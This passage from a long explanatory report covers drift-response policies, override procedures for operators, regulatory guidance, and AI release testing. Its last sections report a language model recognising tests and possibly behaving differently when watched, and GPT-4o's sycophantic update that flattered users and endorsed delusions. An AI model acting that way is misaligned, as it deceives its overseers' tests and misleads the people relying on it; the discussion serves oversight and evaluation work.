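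To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also do better on the cases where exactly one of them was right. If only the new model was right in *a* cases and only the old model in *b*, then (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*) must be at least 1. With 36 cases against 24, the result is 12 / √60 = 1.55, and the new model stays. With 32 against 28, it is 0.52, and RAR keeps the old one. The test is lenient, since a new model that is no better would pass about one time in six.

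After a rollback, RAR pauses retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the new model performed poorly, RAR enters a soft hold of 1,500 records. It can end this hold early if accuracy collapses, provided that a minimum time has passed, enough outcomes are available and the data are clean. If the data were corrupted, RAR enters a hard hold, which it cannot end early even if accuracy collapses, because retraining on corrupted data is unsafe. The hard hold ends after 200 clean records in a row or after 5,000 records, whichever comes first.

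A whole cycle takes about 6,390 records with the tested delay in outcomes. The control room learns outcomes the same evening, but a cycle would still take about 3,990 half-hours, or 83 days, and summer would be over by then. The control room could shorten the trial by running both models in the background, because demand doesn't depend on which forecast the company uses. Comparing them over 600 half-hours would take under two weeks. A hospital can't always do this, because a model's alerts change what happens to patients.

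### The test on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on eight real data streams, covering subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and forest cover, and five with artificial changes or corruption. They compared it with six other policies:

- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 records
- retraining after every alarm and using the new model at once
- sending alerts but never retraining
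- retraining after every alarm and giving each new model a trial
- retraining after an alarm only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for the system's actions. The researchers expressed the penalty for retraining in prediction errors, so a penalty of 100 means that one retraining lowers the score as much as 100 wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the retraining penalty, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

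The main hypothesis, that RAR would beat all the simpler policies on most combinations of stream and penalty, failed. When a retraining counted as much as one error, either scheduled retraining or retraining after every alarm had the best score, or tied for it, on every stream. Among the six policies that ignore penalties, RAR had an average rank of 3.65, compared with 1.77 for scheduled retraining and 2.15 for retraining after every alarm, although these differences were not statistically significant. With penalties this low, the careful checks mostly delayed useful updates.

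RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat never responding, scheduled retraining and retraining after every alarm over some range of retraining costs.

| Data stream | Price of one retraining, in prediction errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption followed by an abrupt change | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover, unaltered | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with a gradual change | 162 to 1,984 |
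| Electricity, with an abrupt change | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, retraining more freely is better, and above them, doing nothing is better. If a retraining costs $2,000 and a wrong prediction costs $10, one retraining costs as much as 200 errors, which is within three of the four ranges. If a wrong prediction costs $1,000, one retraining costs as much as only two errors, and a simpler policy would probably be better. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the answer depended on which cases went to the new model during its trial.

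RAR also needs enough data between changes to finish a cycle. It did well on a stream of insect-sensor data with at least 25,497 records between abrupt changes. On a weather stream whose pattern reversed every 2,253 records, it did worse than never responding in 25 of 30 runs. But only seven streams allowed a fair test of this explanation, and one of RAR's wins became a loss with a different type of model.

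Trials of new models usually did more harm than good. When a retraining counted the same as one error in the score, RAR scored better on 11 of the 13 streams without the trials, and therefore without any rollbacks. The trials rejected many new models that would have been useful. On the corruption stream mentioned earlier, RAR rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began, but it still scored worse than retraining after every alarm, at about 301,500 against 327,300. One likely reason is that RAR trained its models on fewer records, which was a disadvantage because the relation they had to learn had not changed.

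RAR did avoid unnecessary retraining. Before the first artificial change or corruption, it retrained twice per run on both altered electricity streams, while a policy of retraining after every alarm did so 17 times. On the other three altered streams, RAR retrained about a quarter to a third as often as that policy. Real changes in the underlying data may have prompted some of these early retrainings. For a bank that needs outside approval for each new model, retraining less often could matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

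The evidence for using two kinds of hold is weaker. In the planned test, neither RAR nor a version with one fixed hold was locked when the real change arrived, so the test couldn't distinguish them. The researchers then built a data stream in which the timing would matter. The fixed hold was still blocking retraining in all 30 runs when the change came, whereas RAR's hard hold had ended 146 records earlier. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed hold. If the change had come 200 records earlier, both would have been locked, so the result shows only that separate holds can help.

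A deployer shouldn't copy RAR's settings without testing them. Of 21 changes to individual settings, 10 helped on one group of streams and hurt on another. All the streams contained tabular data, and the task was to predict categories, so the results may not carry over to a numerical forecast in gigawatts.

### Cost-aware retraining

RAR's gates don't take the price of retraining into account. The cost-aware policy does, following an earlier proposal by Žliobaitė and colleagues to treat a model update as an investment. After an alarm, it retrains only if

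lost accuracy × expected records until the next alarm ≥ price of retraining

If the model has lost 5 percentage points of accuracy and the next alarm is likely to come after another 10,000 records, retraining could avoid 500 errors. The policy is therefore to retrain if doing so is considered no worse than making 500 errors. This assumes that a new model would recover all the lost accuracy.

The cost-aware policy beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as 1 or 10 errors. At 100 errors, RAR was ahead on five streams. At 1,000, RAR was ahead on five and clearly behind on seven, but two of its wins were very large. On both forest-cover streams, the cost-aware policy almost stopped retraining, and its accuracy fell to 42.5% on one and 25.4% on the other.

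The policy's weak point is its estimate of how long a new model will be useful. It uses the average interval between past alarms, with a minimum of 2,700 records. At that minimum, if one retraining is counted as equal to 1,000 errors, the policy won't retrain until accuracy has fallen by 37 percentage points, even if a better model would be useful long after the next alarm. Delaying a retraining can also cause more alarms. On the flight-delay data, the policy delayed one retraining by 210 records, and the older model then triggered 38 alarms, compared with 15 under the policy that retrained at every alarm. The policy that delayed ended up retraining more often than the one that didn't.

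A control room would do better to use the reason for the change to estimate how long a new model will stay useful. A new tariff may last for years, but a heatwave may end before the new model is ready.

### Drift2Act

RAR's alerts leave the doubtful model in service, so they don't protect anyone who has to act on its predictions in the meantime. Drift2Act, a controller that Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, falls back first and makes repairs afterwards. At each step it does the following:

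1. It uses changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and any available outcomes to estimate the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and a shift affecting only one subgroup.
2. It requests the outcomes of a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the model's current error rate.
3. If the limit is at most 20%, it chooses among cheap actions: doing nothing, correcting the model's confidence, adjusting the model slightly to the new inputs, or requesting more outcomes. It weighs the expected benefit of each action under each type of shift against its cost.
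4. If the limit is above 20%, it passes selected cases to a fallback such as human review. It also schedules a rollback, or retraining if it rolled back too recently.

The upper limit in step 2 works like the anytime-valid tests described earlier, so the chance that it is ever too low is at most 5%. Drift2Act falls back unless there is strong evidence that the error rate is acceptable. The cost threshold could use the same information, but it depends instead on the probability that the model is invalid.

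Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on simulated streams of tissue slides, pictures of objects and altered photographs. The table shows the number of steps on which the error rate exceeded 20%, and the total cost of actions on the tissue slides, in the study's own units.

| Policy | Tissue slides | Object pictures | Altered photographs | Cost, tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 46 | 63 | 52 | 3.2 |
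| Abstain when confidence is low | 14 | 27 | 19 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 7 | 11 | 8 | 18.7 |
| Adjust the model constantly | 3 | 6 | 4 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24.6 |

Drift2Act had the fewest unsafe steps and used a moderate amount of resources. Abstention alone used few resources but didn't repair the model, and on the tissue slides it took 160 steps to return to a safe error rate, compared with 62 for Drift2Act. Drift2Act recovered in 54 steps when outcomes were immediate and in 78 when they arrived 100 steps late.

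These results probably make the controller look safer than it would be in practice. Once it passes a case to a person, that case no longer counts towards the error rate, so the rate leaves out the person's mistakes. Passing cases on costs only 0.3 units a step, compared with 12 for retraining, and the cost doesn't rise when reviewers are overloaded.

The published settings are also hard to reconcile with the results. The upper limit is the error rate in the sample plus a margin for uncertainty:

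margin = √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of sampled outcomes and δ is the chance of error allowed at that step. The controller requests at most 64 outcomes at a time. With 64 outcomes and no errors at all, the formula gives a limit of 31% at the first step and 45% by step 1,000, both above the 20% threshold. Even at the first step, it would take about 180 outcomes without an error to pass. Unless the controller combines outcomes from several steps, which the published procedure does not explain, it would be in fallback all the time.

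Drift2Act and RAR can't be compared directly because the two studies used different data and scores. RAR rolls back only during the trial of a new model, when the previous version is an obvious alternative. Drift2Act has no trial for new models and can roll back whenever the upper limit is too high. Rolling back helps if the last retraining caused the problem, but it wouldn't help on the 40 °C evening, because last year's model would be extrapolating too.

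## Who may override a model and who must be told

A threshold for falling back is useful only if someone on duty has the authority to act on it. When a gap of −2.4 GW appears at 17:00, the operator has less than an hour to act and shouldn't have to use part of it finding out whether a supervisor must approve. The deployer can write down in advance who may override the model, on what evidence and by when, what they must record, whom they must tell, and who may put the model back in service.

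### A procedure for the control room

Suppose a standby power station takes 30 minutes to start, so the company has to decide by 17:30 how much generation to run at 18:00. It could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the weighted figure, 38.46 GW | Software | Both feeds pass the routine checks | 17:05 |
| Fall back and keep extra power stations ready | Operator alone | A gap of at least 2.4 GW, unless a second set of meters shows no gap | 17:15 |
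| Schedule less than the weighted figure | Operator and shift supervisor together | The second meters and the supply balance both confirm the readings | 17:30 |
| Keep the model out of service after tonight | Duty engineer | The evening's log and checks on the model's inputs | Next morning |
| Put the model back in service | Head of forecasting | Accurate background predictions in similar weather | Weekly review |

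The operator may decide alone to fall back because that is the cautious choice and a needless fallback costs only $50,000. Scheduling less than the weighted figure requires two people because it saves money if the meters are right but risks a shortage if they are wrong. The supervisor should look at the readings before hearing the operator's conclusion, since a second opinion adds little if it only repeats the first.

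If nobody answers the phone, the operator should be able to fall back without permission. Once the second meters agree with the first, the probability of shift is 32%. Keeping the model then has an expected cost of 0.32 × $950,000 = $304,000, compared with 0.68 × $50,000 = $34,000 for falling back. If the operator needed permission to fall back, each unanswered call would cost the company $270,000 on average. Scheduling less than the weighted figure, however, should require the supervisor's agreement, and without it the operator should keep the higher figure.

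The procedure would also fail if it required too many calls. With the probabilities used earlier, about 3.1% of comparisons show a gap of at least 2.4 GW. If the operator had to call the duty engineer about every such gap, at any half-hour of the day, the engineer would get about 540 calls a year and would probably stop taking them seriously. At the evening peak alone there would be about 11 such gaps a year, and the second meters would agree in about five of them, which is few enough for an engineer to investigate properly.

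The operator should write the log entry before 18:00, because people find it hard to record their doubts honestly once they know the outcome. The entry needs the prediction, the live signal, both standard errors, the results of the checks, the figure chosen, the reason and the names of those who decided. Software can add the outcome later and compare the override with the default. If the operator and supervisor chose 37.8 GW and demand was 38.0 GW, they were 0.2 GW too low, while the weighted figure would have been 0.46 GW too high. With only a few overrides a year, the company would need several years to find out whether they help.

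The duty engineer, the incoming shift and everyone else who uses the forecast need to know that the model is out of service, and the meter technicians need to know about any suspected fault. If the company's traders keep buying power for 40.0 GW while the control room schedules 38 GW, the company will pay for electricity it doesn't expect to need.

Somebody also has to be responsible for deciding when to restore the model. If the model is sound, every extra day of fallback wastes $50,000. A fixed weekly review prevents a temporary fallback from becoming permanent through neglect.

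### The sepsis model at Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that alerted staff to patients who might have sepsis, because it was producing spurious alerts. The model came from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, reports the case and attributes the spurious alerts to changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Once many patients had a fever from COVID-19, a fever implied a lower risk of bacterial sepsis than before. Such a change in the relationship between an input and the outcome is called concept shift.

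Staff noticed the problem without a statistical test. The letter gives the case as an example of a mismatch between a model's predictions and clinicians' judgement. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to stop using the model. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter, so this is an insider's account, and it leaves out how long the decision took and how much evidence the committee wanted.

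*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the daily number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% after the first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. With those changes, a ward that used to have 100 patients and 10 alerts a day would have 65 patients and about 14 alerts, or 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

These figures measure the burden on staff better than the model's accuracy. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a sound model would have given more alerts per patient. To separate that effect from concept shift, the hospitals would have had to check how many alerts were correct. A committee could still reasonably switch off a model whose alerts overwhelm nurses, whatever the cause.

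The model may also have had problems unrelated to the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which a sepsis algorithm missed two-thirds of cases and often gave false alarms. The article also attributes those results to the pandemic, but the data are from before it. A procedure that responds only when a model gets worse would not catch one that was poor from the start, so the deployer also needs a minimum standard that the model must meet before anyone relies on it.

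The predictions of such a model are less independent of clinical judgement than they appear. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that one common sepsis tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Its predictions may have reflected doctors' suspicions, as shown by what they ordered. A study cited in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* also found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a test and then sees the risk score rise, the rise may reflect the doctor's own suspicion, in which case agreement between the doctor and the model is less informative than disagreement.

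Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians report predictions that conflict with their judgement, unusual patients and changes in practice. A committee should monitor accuracy, check changes to software and equipment, and decide whether to retrain a model or temporarily switch it off. It should also make reporting easy and tell people what happened to the concerns they reported. This division makes sense for alerts that individual doctors can ignore, because each doctor can deal with the patient at hand while the committee takes time to meet. But a control room has to choose one forecast by 17:30, so it needs somebody on duty who can make the first decision alone.

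### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
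- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even in normal use, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

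These articles specify whom a deployer must tell, but the deployer must choose its own evidence thresholds, deadlines and rules for restoring the system. Article 14 ensures that an operator can disregard a prediction that conflicts with a live signal, but gives no guidance on when to do so. It also gives no guidance on faulty live signals, although Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and representative.

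The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The control room may not have to comply with Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which applies to AI on the Act's high-risk list. That list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. A forecast that only helps to schedule generation is probably not a safety component, but software that disconnects customers to protect the grid might be. A company that expects a dispute over this would do well to follow Article 26 anyway, since naming an overseer and keeping logs for six months takes little effort.

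### US banking guidance before and after April 2026

American bank supervisors used to give unusually clear advice on overrides in SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued that guidance. On 17 April 2026, they and a third agency replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

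| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Document them, examine the reasons and track the results | No passage on overrides, only on overlays and adjustments when a model no longer performs as expected |
| Disagreement with another estimate | Investigate, but don't assume the model is wrong | Comparison with other models is one way to check a design |
| Power to restrict a model | Risk-control staff should have it | Banks should define responsibilities clearly |
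| Who hears about problems | Users and senior management, with a plan for correction | Left to the bank |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

SR 11-7 defined an override as any case in which users ignored, altered or reversed a model's output based on expert judgement. It said that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

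The frequency of overrides doesn't show whether they are justified, so a bank should also track their results. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused because it predicted that 20% of them would default. If only 5% default, the model is rejecting good customers and needs revision. If 20% default, the model was right, and the bank should restrict the officers' overrides. SR 11-7 also warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for lending may dispute many refusals and hardly any approvals, so the bank should count overrides of refusals and approvals separately.

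SR 11-7 comes fairly close to addressing a conflict between a prediction and a live signal. It covers comparisons between a model and a benchmark, which can be another model or outside data. It calls for an investigation into the source and size of any discrepancy, but the benchmark is itself an estimate and may be wrong. This is sound advice for an analyst with a month to investigate, but it gives an operator no rule for which figure to use in the meantime.

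SR 26-2 omits both the advice on overrides and this caution about benchmarks. Under it, banks should still have procedures for responding to problems and expose models to "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to bring about changes. The new guidance is explicitly non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

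Excluding generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) leaves a larger gap, so a bank must rely on its general risk management to decide how to control them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both kinds. Until supervisors publish more specific guidance, a bank could reasonably keep its SR 11-7 override procedure and apply it to these systems too, because the new guidance does not discourage this.

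### Operational technology and medical devices

Power grids, water works and factories run on what engineers call operational technology, computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in such systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). (CISA is the American cybersecurity agency.) The advice is voluntary, but much of it could go straight into the control room's procedure:

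- Train staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid.
- Set thresholds for returning to systems without AI.
- Include ways to bypass or replace the AI in safety and incident procedures.
- Log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.
- Require vendors to give operators control over disabling AI features, and to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice.

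The most direct advice in these documents for a conflict between a prediction and a live signal is to check another sensor and, if the AI is wrong, return to a system without it. But the agencies treat sensors mainly as a check on the AI, and give no steps for deciding which to believe when the sensor is doubtful. In the control room, a meter fault was twice as likely as distribution shift after the first gap, so an operator who rejected the model because of that meter would often be wrong. The deployer also has to set the thresholds and deadlines, and decide who may act on them.

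For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals mostly with manufacturers. Under its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device and the tests they must pass, then make those changes without a new application once FDA has authorised the plan. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after sale, respond to deterioration and inform users. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a closer evaluation.

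Under FDA's older rules on device injuries, a hospital has ten working days to report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to, both to FDA and to the manufacturer. It must normally report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same time. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody. A hospital could therefore switch off a device because of false alerts without reporting the problem, and other hospitals with the same product might not learn of it. None of these FDA policies covers what a doctor should do when an AI device's prediction conflicts with a patient's current condition.

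### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of people who monitor AI systems for NIST, the American standards institute, through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others wanted to know who was responsible for fixing incidents, and where to report odd behaviour by a model as opposed to a security flaw.

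Participants also complained of a lack of thresholds for deciding when a deviation requires action, and of reliable outcomes to compare with the model's output. Logs are often scattered across systems, which can make an incident hard to reconstruct. If the forecasting software records times in GMT and the meters record them in British summer time, a reviewer who matches entries by timestamp will compare each forecast with a reading taken an hour too early. Participants reported trouble finding qualified staff and said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents.

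These are opinions from people who chose to attend workshops, and much of the discussion was about generative AI. They show that such problems exist, but not how common the problems are in hospitals or control rooms. Rao and colleagues document the problems but don't propose a procedure to solve them.

Finlayson and colleagues advise making reporting easy. One participant commented that automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, are likely to be ignored or answered only by unhappy users. If 20 nurses complain about a sepsis model, the committee can't tell whether they come from a group of 25 who have had trouble or a group of 1,000 who mostly have not. It could use the complaints to decide where to look, then check a random sample of alerts to estimate how many are wrong.

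### Time, skill and blame

A right to override may mean little in practice if operators have no time to use it, have lost the skill to judge when they should, or expect to be punished if they are wrong. Automation bias, which kept the *Royal Majesty*'s officers from comparing their two receivers, makes all three problems worse.

If the checks take ten minutes and reaching the supervisor takes five, a gap that appears after 17:15 leaves no time for a joint decision. Displaying the second meters and the supply balance beside the forecast might cut the checks to two minutes. If a gap appears too late even for these shorter checks, the operator must be able to act alone, or the company needs an automatic fallback.

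The security agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An individual operator might go years without practicing an override, because there are only about five cases a year, divided among several shifts. An easy remedy is for operators to write down their own estimate on ordinary evenings before they see the model's forecast. They would get practice and feedback the same night, and the company would learn which operators' estimates add anything to the forecast.

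Fear of blame can change the decision even when the operator has plenty of time and skill. The threshold for falling back was C / (C + L), or 5% with the company's costs, but the operator may weigh blame instead. If a needless fallback brings the same reprimand as wrongly trusting the model, C and L are equal for the operator, and the threshold rises to 50%. At a 32% probability of shift, the operator would then keep using the model, though the company would want a fallback. The two thresholds would match only if wrongly trusting the model brought 19 times as much blame as a needless fallback. In practice, it may well bring less blame, because an operator who trusted the model can say that the computer was wrong.

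Managers who review an override should check whether the evidence in the log justified the decision when the operator made it, and not judge the decision by its outcome. Most fallbacks turn out to be needless even when operators apply the cost threshold correctly, so a manager who reprimands operators for needless fallbacks punishes them for following the procedure. This is also a reason to complete the log before the outcome is known.

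A fair rule would protect anyone who followed the procedure, including those who followed the model's prediction when the evidence favoured it, and would require an explanation from anyone who departed from the procedure. It can't protect every override, because some are based on hunches, like those of the recruiters who hired against the test score.

The official texts offer limited help to operators who override a model. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, and the Act extends European whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Neither provision expressly protects an operator who makes a reasonable override that turns out badly. SR 11-7, the American supervisory guidance, states that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and recommends pay and a workplace culture that support it. The guidance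 was written with model reviewers in mind, but the same three conditions would suit operators.

A deployer can use its log to test whether the objection applies. If the second meters confirmed a large gap at the evening peak five times in a year and the operators fell back only once, their right to override has little effect in practice. The deployer should then interview the operators about the other four evenings before changing the model or the threshold.

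## When pre-release tests and live use disagree about an AI system

The model predicts 40.0 GW at 18:00. The standard error of 0.8 GW is a separate prediction, made by engineers, about how far off the model will be. They measured its errors on past evenings and expect tonight's to be of similar size.

For a general-purpose AI system, such as the language model behind ChatGPT, most of the predictions that matter are about how the system itself will behave. Before a release, the developer uses tests to make these predictions, for example that the system will invent facts in 300 of every 100,000 replies. After the release, the live data come from complaints, ratings and samples of real conversations. If these data contradict the predictions, the developer has to decide whether to keep the system in service.

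### Why the tests can be wrong

People use a system in ways that controlled tests don't reproduce, as Rao and colleagues note, and some tests are unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, builds one set of test prompts from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, compares results on these prompts with live use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in reply to 15.9% of the difficult prompts, but in only 0.038% of live replies. Such tests can also get the direction of a change wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

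Pre-release tests can miss rare failures even when the prompts are realistic. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses. The chance that it never appears in 10,000 tests is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. A model could therefore get a perfect test score and still fail about 100 times in 10 million uses after release. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer would need about 300,000 tests.

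Developers can get more information from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the ten riskiest prompts. If p is the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest prompt, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.01% for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 0.1% for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three-quarters of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce a bad answer about 2% of the time.

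When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but such forecasts are more useful than assuming that a failure nobody has seen will never happen. The method assumes that test prompts and live prompts come from the same source, so it can't correct for unrealistic tests.

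A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of every kind of traditional test, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced some test results, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it.

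A model that can distinguish tests from real conversations could misbehave much more often in live use than in testing. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations. Running more tests would measure the 0.01% rate more precisely but bring it no closer to the rate in live use.

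### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

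OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI reviewed their ratings and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went by the users' positive response and released it.

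The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that the tests were misleading. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours, which removed the update about five days after the rollout began.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had started using to train the model. According to OpenAI, users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so training on their ratings could make the model more sycophantic while raising its test score. The control room has the same problem when the prediction and the live signal share an error, because they can agree and both be wrong.

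OpenAI already had a better standard in its Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The spec discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the spec.

The testers' doubts were justified, although hunches are usually a poor reason to override a model. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease was no evidence of a problem with this one. A developer could find out how reliable such doubts are by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happened afterward. Meanwhile, a vague doubt can justify a specific test, in this case one for sycophancy, even if it isn't strong enough to block a release.

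OpenAI promised to add such tests. It also said it would block releases over problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, even if the only evidence was qualitative and an A/B test looked good. It said volunteers would try some updates first.

### Degraded Claude responses in August 2025

Test results and user reports conflicted for longer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but the company's tests did not detect the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models.

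| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4–12 September |

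Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The first fault therefore ran for about three weeks before anyone looked for it, and a month before the first fix. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test on a correctly configured server also can't reveal that live requests are going to the wrong one. Anthropic blames the faults on its infrastructure alone, so the tests may have measured the model accurately while users received worse responses. As with data corruption in the control room, the faults were in the software around the model, so retraining would not have helped. Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty code, and said it would run quality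 tests continuously on its live systems.

The share of bad answers also understated how many people had a problem. According to a notice quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, the faults affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, if each request carries the same independent risk, someone who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one bad answer. In practice, follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had many bad answers while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

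### User complaints as a live signal

One could object that user complaints are too biased and noisy to set against careful tests. People who complain are not typical users, a popular post can prompt thousands of others, and some people will complain even when the model hasn't changed. Both companies' experience supports the objection. Anthropic could not at first tell the complaints from ordinary variation, and OpenAI's user ratings were misleading.

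Much of the noise comes from counting all complaints together. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 5% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall complaint rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.03%. Nobody would notice that increase if the rate often moves between 0.9% and 1.1%. If 16% of answers are degraded, the rate is 1.64%, which is easy to notice. Anthropic could have found a 5% rate on the faulty servers much sooner by sorting complaints by server. It lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

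Comparing groups also removes much of the bias. If bad-tempered users complain more than others on every server, the difference between servers is still informative. The comparison fails when the change affects what people complain about. A flattering model may get fewer complaints for the same mistakes, so a larger A/B test of GPT-4o based on the same ratings might only have made OpenAI more confident. To detect that kind of fault, somebody has to judge a random sample of conversations against a written standard, whether or not the users liked the answers.

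The weight of a complaint also depends on how specific it is. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer is a fault no matter who reports it, but a remark that the model "seems worse" needs other evidence. Anthropic says specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults.

### OpenAI's long-running model

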